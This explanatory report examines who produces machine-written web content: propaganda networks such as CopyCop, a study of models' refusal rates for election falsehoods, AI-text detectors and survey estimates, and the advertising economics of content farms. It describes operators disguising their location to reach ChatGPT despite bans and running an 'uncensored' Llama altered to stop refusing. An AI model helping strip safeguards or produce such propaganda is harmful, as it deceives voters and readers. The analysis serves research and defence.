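Some Chinese operators still use American chatbots. The two Chinese groups in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT to write social media posts, even though OpenAI blocks access from China and they had to disguise their location. One group was probably part of a private technology company working for provincial governments. The group generated comments that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and asked for code to automate logging in to social media accounts. OpenAI said it could not determine why these groups chose an American model when capable Chinese ones were available.

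Some propagandists use closed commercial models despite the risk of a ban, perhaps because a banned user can often open another account. Better English or habit might also explain the choice. The 2023 argument that propagandists would naturally choose a model nobody can monitor was too simple.

Many of the people involved are contractors, which makes it harder to separate commercial from political use. A Russian operation that OpenAI (2025) investigated also made advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI thought this was consistent with a company that runs covert campaigns for hire alongside ordinary advertising. Such a company has commercial reasons for choosing a model even when its customer is a government.

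### CopyCop

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is the clearest example of a propaganda network that moved to open-weight models. It is the Russian operation that included DC Weekly. Recorded Future concluded that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs its websites. He has support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

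The network had set up over 300 websites in 2025 by September. At least 141 posed as French news outlets and 35 as American ones, while 94 had targeted Germany around its federal election. Others impersonated political parties or belonged to an invented fact-checking organisation. That organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before.

As at DC Weekly, most of the material on these sites is rewritten news, which serves as filler until the operators need a site for a fabricated story. By the time of the study, only six of the 35 American sites had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished news, so a visitor might easily take one for an ordinary content farm.

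Several pieces of evidence suggest that the network uses its own copies of models based on Llama 3, which Meta released for download in 2024:

- An article from February 2025 contained a leaked reply in which the model gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge. The closest match Recorded Future found was a Llama model with a limit of March 2023. This is weak evidence by itself, because models often get that date wrong.
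- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, meaning one that somebody had altered so that it no longer refused requests.
- Dougan told French journalists in June 2025 that he did not rely on commercial AI services. Their footage showed code on his screen for running a language model locally.
- Recorded Future found a login page for a privately run chatbot on a web address connected to him.
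- The Washington Post and the US Treasury had both reported that the GRU helped pay for his servers.

Dougan is a propagandist who enjoys provoking his investigators, so his claims deserve suspicion. But the evidence from the funding and the login page doesn't depend on his word, and the leaked text is at least compatible with what he says. Recorded Future judged it very likely that the network hosts its own models. It was less certain about which versions, and it did not estimate how many of the articles those models had written.

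Dougan complained at the round table that no very good model existed for promoting Russian news because the available ones had a Western bias. He said "we need to train it from the Russian perspective" and that he had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to train on. He may also have wanted a different model to avoid bans, but the remarks Recorded Future quotes are about bias.

The change probably made the writing less reliable, because altering a model to stop it refusing can also make it worse at following instructions. The versions that Recorded Future thought most likely are also small, with about 8 billion parameters. The leaked text fits this explanation. One published article included output from the model stating that the material it had been given was unclear and requesting more context. Recorded Future argued that such mistakes make it harder for the network to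 publish consistently without exposing itself.

That argument is plausible but lacks a comparison. DC Weekly's operators had also left a model's notes in their articles, so carelessness must explain some of the errors. To show that the new models were worse, someone would have to count the mistakes per thousand articles before and after the change.

CopyCop also helps clarify the marginal risk of open-weight models. The network could already rewrite news and invent stories before it adopted them. Open weights gave it a model that it could retrain to suit Russian propaganda and that no outsider could switch off. The output was clumsier, but the network still expanded into new countries and languages.

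### Do closed models refuse more often?

Williams and colleagues found that closed models did not reliably refuse to write propaganda, which weakens Dougan's complaint. They tested nine open-weight models and four closed ones. Half of their 2,200 requests concerned false information about voting in British towns, such as a changed election date, and the rest concerned claims about members of parliament, such as an arrest for drug possession. The researchers asked directly, without trying to trick the models.

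Only three models refused more than 10% of the requests in either half: the open-weight Llama 2 and Gemma, and the closed Gemini 1.0 Pro. Llama 2 refused most often, and much more often than the newer Llama 3. OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Mistral refused none of the requests.

Across all the models, 12.4% of requests about politicians and 6.8% of those about voting were refused. More often, the models evaded the task, for instance by writing something more neutral than the user had wanted. They did this in 17.5% of answers about politicians and 21.4% of those about voting. Many of these evasions came from the oldest models, which also produced a lot of incoherent text, so some apparent evasions may have been failures of ability.

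The results don't prove that ten of the 13 models had bad safeguards, because many of the requests looked harmless. One asked for a short biography for a left-wing resident of a particular town, and another for a tweet complaining that an MP had approved a nuclear power station. A model that rejected all such requests would be useless to many honest people. Williams and colleagues made this point themselves, and suggested that developers and platforms look for patterns of misuse across many requests.

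The researchers then tested whether readers could recognise the machine-written text. Each of 2,340 participants in Britain saw material from one model mixed with an equal amount written by people, and labelled each item as human or AI. The material included the first two sentences of news articles, and social media biographies, posts and replies.

Participants labelled the machine-written items as human more than half the time for nine of the 13 models. Llama 3 had the highest rate at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. On average, both passed as human more often than the human writing shown beside them. Some much smaller open-weight models did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Most models were least convincing when writing about a changed election date in London for participants who lived there.

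A propagandist in 2024 could therefore use an open-weight model without losing much quality in short texts. CopyCop's experience suggests that this is less true of smaller models. Williams and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the versions CopyCop probably uses. Two sentences of news are also easier to get right than hundreds of full articles a day. Readers may also think a human wrote a text without believing what it says.

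Operators have little financial reason to prefer open or closed models. Williams and colleagues estimated that producing ten news articles a day for a month would cost about $4,500 with hired writers, 30 cents with Gemini, and $9 with the larger Llama 3 on a rented computer. Small open-weight models can run on an ordinary personal computer for almost nothing. The difference between 30 cents and $9 is trivial to anyone used to paying writers, so convenience, control and the risk of a ban are more likely to determine which model operators choose.

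### How the evidence favours finding closed models

All 14 operations in OpenAI's five reports used a closed model, because the reports could only include operations that used ChatGPT. The number of such reports therefore doesn't measure the share of propagandists who use closed models.

Known cases could greatly overstate the share of operations that use closed models if those operations are easier to trace. Suppose 100 operations use closed models and 100 use open-weight ones, and investigators expose the operation and identify its model in 40% of the closed cases but only 5% of the open-weight ones. The public would learn of 40 closed cases and five open-weight ones, so closed models would seem to account for 89% of operations when they actually account for half.

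Those percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But there are good reasons to think *p* is much larger than *q*. A developer can search its own logs, follow up a tip from a social media company, and connect a user's requests with posts online. Investigators looking into a self-hosted model depend on leaked text, exposed servers, informants, and operators who reveal their own methods. Dougan discussed his methods at a public event and then let a television crew film his screen, but a more discreet operator with the same equipment might never have been noticed.

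The bias makes closed models look worse only in some respects. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it catches abusers, and its reports also draw attention to the open-weight models of Chinese competitors. Its claims about what users did with ChatGPT are still the best evidence available, because they rest on records that outsiders lack. Its statements about other models deserve more caution, because they are often based on what a banned user wrote.

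Careless operators are over-represented too, whichever model they use. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian operators exposed in October 2026 had wanted to reduce their workload, and that this shortcut helped get them caught. Disciplined groups are likely to leave fewer traces of any kind.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty by checking how much of a random sample of machine-written web pages came from their own models. OpenAI was able to tell that the supposed institute's articles did not come from its models, and it could run a similar check on the sample. Google and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, could do the same. The results would be incomplete, because people edit text before publishing it and companies don't keep every record forever, but they would provide an estimate of each company's share,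 which leaked phrases and lists of banned accounts cannot.

### How much of the claim survives?

The best argument that closed systems produce most commercial slop is that publishers have little incentive to avoid them. Someone who wants cheap articles about recipes or celebrities will seldom get a refusal, and has less reason than a foreign intelligence agency to fear a ban. Commercial chatbots also cost very little and require no technical skill, so most small publishers probably don't run their own models.

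This suggests that closed commercial systems probably write most of this material, but it doesn't support a percentage. The conclusion is weaker for large content farms, which publish enough for small savings to matter and can afford a programmer to set up an open model. They may also buy publishing software that sends requests to whichever model is cheapest, including open-weight models hosted by another company, so the publisher might not know which model wrote a given article.

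The evidence does not show whether most state operations and their contractors use open or closed models. Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators have all used ChatGPT, some of them repeatedly and despite bans. CopyCop very likely produces its filler with open-weight models, and the documents from China describe a preference for such models that OpenAI could not confirm. Some operators use both, so a simple division into open and closed is misleading.

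The 2023 warning that propagandists would run models beyond any developer's control was correct about at least one large network, CopyCop. CopyCop may be an exception, or other networks may do the same but be harder to investigate.

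## How much of the web is written by machines, and how is that measured?

By 2026, about half of newly published English-language articles were mainly machine-written. The share of all web pages that contain machine-written text is lower, because the web also holds decades of older pages. Estimates from several groups range from about 10% of English pages to about 24% of pages in all languages.

These figures all depend on AI detectors, programs that estimate from a text's patterns whether a language model wrote it. Detectors make mistakes, and where machine-written text is rare, most of the texts they flag may be human-written.

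### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine-written text. The 2019 detectors for Grover and GPT-2 worked this way, as does the commercial detector Pangram. Pangram's maker has also released an open-weight version, Open Pangram, a small Llama model with extra training. It scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), so it can also identify text that a person wrote and a model edited.

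Other detectors need no labelled examples, because they measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so another language model usually finds its text less surprising than a person's. Predictability alone can mislead, though, since an odd subject makes any text surprising. Binoculars, a free detector from 2024, allows for this by using two closely related models. It measures how surprising the actual words are to one model, then how surprising the other model's predictions for the same passage are to it, and divides:

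score = surprise at the actual words ÷ surprise at the other model's predictions

A low score means that the text is about as predictable as a model's own writing, so a model probably wrote it.

This method can mistake famous human texts for machine writing. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used 10,000 websites archived in 2014 to test a detection system built on Binoculars. One of the few sites it wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which appears so often in training data that language models can predict it easily. Short texts are also harder to classify. In one test, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written passages of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but 20% of passages half that long.

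Text from newer models is harder to detect. In April 2025 He and Govindan made 45 websites with the AI tool of Wix, a website-building company, and their detection system usually missed at most one. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, they made 67 more sites, and the system detected none of them. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When they replaced Binoculars, the detector in their system, with the commercial version of Pangram, the system caught all 67 Wix sites. But checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars, so researchers who want to survey the whole web have a financial reason to use a weaker detector.

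Detectors also disagree about text that people and models write together. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 258 English texts that people had co-written with language models. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. It isn't obvious which is closer to the truth, because people don't agree on how much help from a model makes a text AI-written. A researcher's choice of detector therefore partly determines what counts as AI-written.

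### How mistakes distort a count

A false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is an AI text that it doesn't flag. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it doesn't flag.

The flagged share of a sample mixes correct flags with false positives. If *p* is the true share of AI texts, then:

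flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives a correction that statisticians originally developed for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction matters most when few texts are machine-written. In tests for Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged about 1.8% of human articles and missed 1.4% of AI ones, which gives a specificity of 98.2% and a sensitivity of 98.6%. Suppose a detector with those error rates flags 3% of a sample:

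true share = (0.03 + 0.982 − 1) ÷ (0.986 + 0.982 − 1) = 0.012 ÷ 0.968 ≈ 1.2%

In a sample of 10,000 pages, the detector would flag 300. It would catch 122 of the about 124 AI-written pages, but the other 178 flagged pages would be written by people. Nearly 60% of the flags would therefore be wrong, even though the detector would classify about 98% of all pages correctly.

If the same detector flagged half of the sample, the corrected figure would be 49.8%, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be wrong. Researchers can largely ignore errors of this size when they find a high share, but not when they find 3%.

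The formula's accuracy depends on the error rates used in it, which vary with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. They ran it on web pages from 2019 to 2021, when almost nobody was publishing machine-written text. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector more than the writing did.

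Researchers can use text from before ChatGPT to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, because nearly all of that text was written by people. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) adjusted two detectors so that each flagged only 1% of Wikipedia articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of new English articles. False positives could account for about one percentage point of that, so at least 4% were probably AI-written. The researchers treated their result as a lower bound because the detectors may have missed some AI-written articles.

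### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, the organisers placed the winning story under review. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the question was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described the case that month.

"Nearly all" refers to how much of the story the detector flagged, not the probability that the detector was right. That probability also depends on how common AI writing is among similar stories, which nobody knows. If 1% of 10,000 prize entries were AI-written, a detector with the error rates from the example above would catch 99 of those 100 stories but also flag 178 human ones, so only 36% of its flags would be correct. If 20% of the entries were AI-written, 93% of its flags would be correct.

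Supporters of the accusation could point to much more accurate detectors. Pangram 4, a recent commercial detector, flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. If it were that accurate on literary fiction, a flag would be strong evidence. But results on web pages are a poor guide to how a detector treats a prize-winning short story, whose style may be unusual in ways the developers never tested.

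People are also more likely to hear about a flagged winner than about the many that pass. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, posted in May 2026 that the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize looked 100% AI-generated. Once readers routinely test winning stories, they will wrongly accuse some honest writers, about two for every 100 human-written winners tested at an error rate of 1.8%.

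Drafts, notes and a document's editing history are better evidence than a detector's flag of whether a particular author used AI. Estimating how much of the web is machine-written is easier, because researchers can correct the total for the detector's known error rates without identifying which flags were wrong.

### New articles

In October 2025, Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots, published *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. The study estimated that new articles written by AI overtook those written by humans in November 2024. It used a single detector, Surfer, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT. TechRadar's headline, *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, overstated the result, since the study counted only new articles.

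In May 2026, Graphite replaced the study with one that averaged the results of three detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. The new estimates were 3.3 percentage points lower on average. The company took 55,400 pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that captures part of the public web about once a month. Each page had to be in English, contain at least 100 words and have a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. It also needed a hidden label that identifies it to search engines as an article, and Graphite's software had to classify it as an article or a list.

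A year after ChatGPT's launch, 35.9% of new articles were mainly AI-generated, and after two years 48% were. The share then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suspects that publishers lost enthusiasm when AI articles did badly in search results.

Detector errors barely affect a figure near 50%. The three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. To measure how often they missed AI-generated articles, Graphite produced 2,000 with each of three recent models. The highest miss rate was 4.9%, for Copyleaks on articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

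The sample is a bigger concern. Publishers who label their pages for search engines may be more eager than others to produce cheap articles in bulk, which would raise the measured AI share. Publishers may also edit a model's draft, and Graphite did not test how well the detectors handle edited drafts. The older articles came from a crawl in March 2026, so anything deleted before then is missing. If many early content farms have closed, the true share for 2023 was higher than Graphite's figure.

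In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a different archive and found a lower share, with about 35% of new English-language websites AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled sites that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, ran Pangram on the longest paragraph of each page, and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

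This is well below Graphite's 50% for the same period, even though it includes text that people wrote with AI's help. Two differences in the samples probably explain much of the gap. Dolezal and colleagues included all kinds of pages and took only one from each site, so a content farm with 20,000 articles counted once in their sample but had 20,000 chances of selection in Graphite's.

The study also examined whether the growth of AI text had made the web less accurate. In its survey of US adults, 75% agreed that they were seeing false information more often as AI content spread. But the monthly samples with more AI text did not contain significantly more false statements. That comparison covers less than three years of data, so it could have missed a modest effect. AI pages were also more alike in content than human pages and much more cheerful in tone.

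### Everything online

Surveys of the whole web include pages too old for a chatbot to have written. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2021. It ran Open Pangram on the text and counted any page that scored 0.2 or more, so the total includes pages that a person wrote and AI substantially edited. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met that threshold.

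Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, the figure was 35%. This averages over more than three years, including 2023, when AI articles were less common, so it should be lower than Graphite's latest 50%. The 35% is less certain than the 10%, because only 10% to 15% of pages state a publication date, and those pages aren't typical of the web.

As a check, Pew Research Center ran about 62,000 pages through a commercial version of Pangram. The two versions agreed on 96% of pages and showed a similar rise over time. Pew also found that between early 2023 and early 2026, em-dashes became about twice as common on the web, and sentences built on the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. These changes are to be expected if AI text is spreading, but they don't show who wrote a page, because people can pick up the same habits from chatbots.

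Visokay and colleagues carried out the largest of these surveys, covering 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages that contained English. They then used a statistical model to correct for the detectors' false positives, estimated from the old pages, and misses, estimated from standard test collections. The model also weighted the sample to match the mix of pages in each snapshot.

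An estimated 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The non-English figure is much less certain, because Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI text in the non-English test collection, which contained text from 2023-era models. AI text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages, and about 6% of both .edu and .gov pages. Most of the difference between commercial and official sites remained among pages of similar length, language and prominence.

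The study measured prominence with PageRank, which scores a website higher when many sites link to it, especially sites that are themselves widely linked. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most prominent group, which includes WordPress.org, Harvard and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least prominent. The two lowest of the six groups accounted for 79% of the increase since 2021. They contain 99% of websites, including a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. A page count gives the roofer's page the same weight as a page that millions of people read, so it is a poor measure of how much AI text a typical person encounters.

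He and Govindan counted websites instead of pages. They scored 15 pages from each site and used the overall pattern of scores to decide whether a model had written most of the site's text. Judging a whole site reduces the effect of a mistake on any one page, and their system wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. It also left nearly all sites unflagged where a model had only polished human writing.

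Among sites that first appeared in the sample in late 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. The share reached 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for January to July 2026. The 2026 sample was small, and the apparent fall may be due to the detector, Binoculars, missing text from newer models, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds. In a separate sample of sites from Bing's results for how-to questions in 2025, 13.6% were mostly machine-written.

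| Study | What it counts | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-generated | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | About 50% since early 2025 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Pangram | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | New English websites with mostly AI-generated text | Binoculars | 20.9% in January–July 2026 |
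| Pew Research Center | All English pages, AI-written or substantially AI-edited | Open Pangram | 10% in July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, AI-generated or AI-edited | Open Pangram, with Binoculars for English | About 24% in August 2026 |

### How a level flow raises the stock

Graphite's flat line since early 2025 and the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found can both be right. Graphite measured the flow, or what publishers add in each period, while Visokay and colleagues measured the stock, or everything online at a given moment. The AI share of the stock keeps rising as long as new pages contain a higher share of AI text than the old pages they join or replace.

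Imagine a web of 1,000 pages, all human-written. Each year 100 of the old pages disappear and 100 new ones take their place. Machines write 20 of the new pages in the first year, 40 in the second, and 50 in each of the next two:

| Year | AI share of new pages | AI share of all pages | Increase in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 2 points |
| 2 | 40% | 6% | 4 points |
| 3 | 50% | 11% | 5 points |
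| 4 | 50% | 16% | 5 points |

The flow is level after the third year, but the stock keeps rising by five points a year. The stock also grows faster in the last two years than in the first two, when the flow was still rising. Faster growth in the stock in 2025–26 than in 2023–24 is therefore compatible with Graphite's plateau.

A level flow can't keep the stock accelerating for long, so if the acceleration continues, it must have another cause. Publishers might be replacing old pages faster, or AI text might be spreading to pages that aren't articles, such as product descriptions. The writing on some established sites has also changed. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found that the later pages looked markedly more machine-written on 14% of them, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

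Pew's figures show a similar acceleration without any statistical model. On .com pages, the flagged share rose by 1.7 points between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, then by 3.9 points over the following year.

The types of page in each sample explain much of the remaining gap between Pew and Graphite. As Search Engine Journal pointed out, Pew's sample included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less use for a chatbot than when writing articles.

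### Why Pew and Visokay disagree

Pew Research Center's disagreement with Visokay and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both measured the stock of web pages, took pages from Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and used Open Pangram. Yet Pew found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay's team found it on 32.8% of English-only pages.

Correcting for detection errors explains little of this. Pew reported the flagged share without correcting it. Its method flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and test collections suggest that Open Pangram catches about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. At those rates, the correction formula raises Pew's 10% to only 12.6%.

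The choice of pages matters more. Visokay's team excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the pages in the archive. Many of these were login screens, menus and other pages with almost no text for a model to write. Pew reported no such filter. If 58% of English pages pass the filter and the excluded pages contain no AI text, then 32.8% of the pages that pass equals 19% of all English pages.

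The two teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay's team used software to separate the main text from menus and footers, while Pew used a page's whole body text, as Common Crawl stores it. Menus and legal notices could dilute the signs of AI in a short article. In a study by He and Govindan, selecting pages with enough original prose cut the share of AI sites that their system missed from 13.7% to 1.5%. They used a different detector, so their result only suggests how much the choice of text could matter for Open Pangram.

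The thresholds differ too. Pew chose 0.2 because it brought its results close to those of the commercial detector Pangram. Visokay's team set their threshold using human texts from a test collection, and their procedure flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% for Pew. The higher rate may come from the threshold, the extracted text or both. The statistical model is meant to remove the extra false positives.

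The definition of an English page may also explain part of the difference between the estimates. If Pew's sample included many pages that combine English with another language, the fairer comparison is with Visokay's English-only and bilingual pages together, which average about 28%.

These explanations overlap, so their effects can't be added up. Visokay and colleagues estimated that if they had included every English page and skipped the text extraction, Open Pangram would have flagged 13% to 19%. They said this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it, which leaves a gap of three to nine points unexplained.

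The ages of the pages in the two studies are also hard to reconcile. If half of the English pages created since ChatGPT's launch contain AI text, as Graphite found for articles, about two-thirds of the pages in Visokay's English-only group would have to be that recent to produce its total of 32.8%. Pew's figures imply that only about a quarter of its pages were that recent. Pages with plenty of text may be newer on average, and owners can rewrite old pages, but neither team measured whether these factors explain the difference.

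The higher estimate, 22.9% to 24.4% for all languages, warrants caution because Visokay's team assumed that the detectors' error rates changed only once after 2021. When the researchers let those rates drift gradually in a small trial, the estimate for the latest pages fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the data which version was right. They kept the simpler assumption because allowing drift meant treating the recent rise in flags as a growing number of mistakes.

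Binoculars, used as a second detector, did little to confirm Open Pangram's results. In recent snapshots, it also flagged only 8% to 13% of the text that Open Pangram flagged. The low overlap could be because Binoculars often misses text from new models, or because many of Open Pangram's flags were wrong.

Pew's method, which produced the lower estimate, may miss AI text on cluttered pages, and its total includes pages with hardly any writing. Visokay's survey is better suited to estimating how much of the web's readable prose involves AI, but its result is less certain than the published range suggests. Running both procedures on the same few thousand pages would show how much the filter, the extracted text and the threshold each contribute to the gap between the estimates.

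Both surveys found a continuing rise in AI text, and far more of it on commercial sites than on government and university sites.

### The forecast of 90%

According to a widely repeated forecast, 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes the forecast to a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency. That report, *Facing reality?*, was about deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio and video) and their implications for law enforcement. It is unclear what calculation, if any, the figure was based on.

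The forecast of 90% by the end of 2026 was far too high for text on the open web. The machine-written share has stayed near half among new English articles, where it is highest, and is a quarter or less across all pages. To reach 90%, publishers would have had to replace nearly all of the older web within four years and write almost everything new with AI.

But the forecast covered "online content" in general, including videos, images and social media posts, which none of these surveys counted. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login, many social media platforms block its crawler, and detectors are unreliable on text as short as a typical post.

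## Who publishes machine-written articles, and what do they gain?

Most people who run AI-written news sites seem to want money, not political influence. Some earn it from advertising, and others by raising websites' search rankings. Ordinary newspapers publish machine-written articles too, usually without telling their readers. Propagandists run a minority of the sites and use the articles mainly as filler.

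Few of these publishers need their articles to be false. They publish false claims unintentionally because checking an article costs far more than generating one.

### How NewsGuard defines and counts AI content farms

NewsGuard keeps the best-known list of AI content farms. Sadeghi and colleagues include a site only if it meets four criteria:

1. There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of the site's content.
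2. There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight.
3. An average reader could assume that human journalists write the site, for example because of its layout or name.
4. The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

A site can qualify without publishing anything false. A newspaper does not qualify if its editors check the AI model's drafts, and neither does a site that discloses its use of AI, even if its articles are bad.

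NewsGuard's first list, in May 2023, had 49 sites. For *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023), analysts used search engines to find phrases that chatbots often produce, such as "as an AI language model". They then looked for similar phrases elsewhere on each site and ran articles through GPTZero, a detector. All 49 sites had published at least one chatbot error message, as expected given how the analysts found them. Most of the sites did not advance misinformation.

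*Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) put NewsGuard's count of AI-written sites at 1,121 in November 2024. The count was 3,006 in March 2026, but by then the method had changed. NewsGuard (2026) announced that it now used Pangram's detector to screen sites for AI-written text, and that its analysts reviewed the results to remove false positives. It said the number of sites was growing by 300 to 500 a month.

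These counts don't form a consistent series. Searching for chatbot phrases finds only careless operators, whereas Pangram can flag a site that has never published an error message. Between November 2024 and March 2026 the list grew by an average of about 118 sites a month, so the rate of 300 to 500 may partly reflect a faster search. The definition may also have changed. A detector can't tell whether an editor checked an article before publication, and the 2026 announcement omits the criterion about human oversight, although the public tracker still includes it.

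*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) gave the latest total, 3,749, in July 2026. That is 743 more than in mid-March, an average increase of fewer than 190 a month. NewsGuard's list of reports still showed the same total after the company published its August briefings, so either growth had slowed or the company was updating the public figure less often.

NewsGuard also sells this data to advertisers, who use the list to avoid such sites, and Pangram's maker sells the detector. Both companies benefit if advertisers think there are many AI content farms and that the number grows every month. The list may still be too short, because a French journalist using other methods has found several times as many sites.

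### How automated advertising pays for the sites

Many AI content farms earn their money from programmatic advertising. A company tells an advertising platform whom it wants to reach and how much it will spend. The platform's software then places the ads on pages those people visit, across millions of websites, and each site's owner receives part of the money. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist quoted by Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, said that advertisers learn a lot about who sees their ads but "not much about the content on the websites".

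In May and June 2023, NewsGuard's analysts found 393 advertisements from 141 major brands on 55 AI-written sites (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms*, 2023). Euronews (2023) pointed out that Google's rules are supposed to keep its advertisements off pages with "spammy automatically-generated content".

The problem persisted in October 2025, when a site called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl if the rapper Bad Bunny performed. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. NewsGuard found advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies beside the story.

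Advertisers were funding misinformation websites before publishers had chatbots. Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024) found that advertising supported 74% of websites that published misinformation from 2019 to 2021. Among the most active advertisers, those that used automated platforms were ten times as likely to appear on such sites as those that did not. The same team's survey for *The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation* found that most company decision-makers did not know their advertisements appeared on these sites. A commentary in Fortune (2023) projected that "made for advertising" sites, AI-written or not, could be taking $17.8 billion from advertisers. The figure is rough because it applies one study's findings to the whole US market, but it suggests that AI content farms joined a large existing business.

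Language models made this business much cheaper to run. An article pays for itself when it gets enough views:

views needed = (cost of the article ÷ income per thousand views) × 1,000

Williams and colleagues' estimates for a month of news articles come to $15 per article for a hired writer, 3 cents for an open-weight model on a rented computer, and a tenth of a cent for Google's closed model Gemini. For illustration, suppose a site earns $2 per thousand views and a person paid $15 an hour takes ten minutes to check an article.

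| How the publisher produces an article | Cost per article | Views needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writer | $15 | 7,500 |
| Open-weight model, unchecked | 3 cents | 15 |
| Gemini, unchecked | 0.1 cents | Fewer than one |
| Gemini, checked by a person | About $2.50 | About 1,250 |

A single view would earn more than it costs to produce an unchecked article with Gemini. Having a person check the article makes it about 2,500 times as expensive, so an operator who expects most articles to get a handful of views can't afford to check them.

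The same is true of a whole site. O'Connor mentions a NewsGuard analyst who created an AI content farm for $100, and E-Commerce Times cites NewsGuard's example of a site that published over 1,200 articles a day. At that rate, a month's 36,000 articles from Gemini would cost $36. Including the $100 to create the site, the operator would recover the $136 with 68,000 views, or fewer than two per article. With human checking, the site would need about 45 million views. These figures leave out the operator's time and any promotion, so real costs would be higher.

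Some operators reportedly earn far more than this. Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French news site Next, told Jordaan that two of them had made over $2 million in three months from one English-language site. At $2 per thousand views, that would take more than a billion views. Either the site earned much more per view than in the example, or the claim is exaggerated.

### Search traffic

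Manach has identified 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French and about 1,500 in English. He checks whether a site's journalists exist and how many articles each one publishes, then looks for other sites with the same owner or advertising account. He avoids AI detectors because he considers them too unreliable. He says that fewer than 300 operators launched more than three-quarters of the sites, and that some networks contain more than 10,000. The number of sites is therefore a poor guide to how many people run them.

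Most of the operators are specialists in search engine optimisation, which means improving a website's position in search results. Press Gazette reports that they earn money in two ways, one of which is selling links. Search engines treat a link from another site as a sign of importance, so a client pays to have many sites link to its own. The linking sites need articles that look plausible to a search engine, but they need hardly any human readers, so advertising income matters much less to them.

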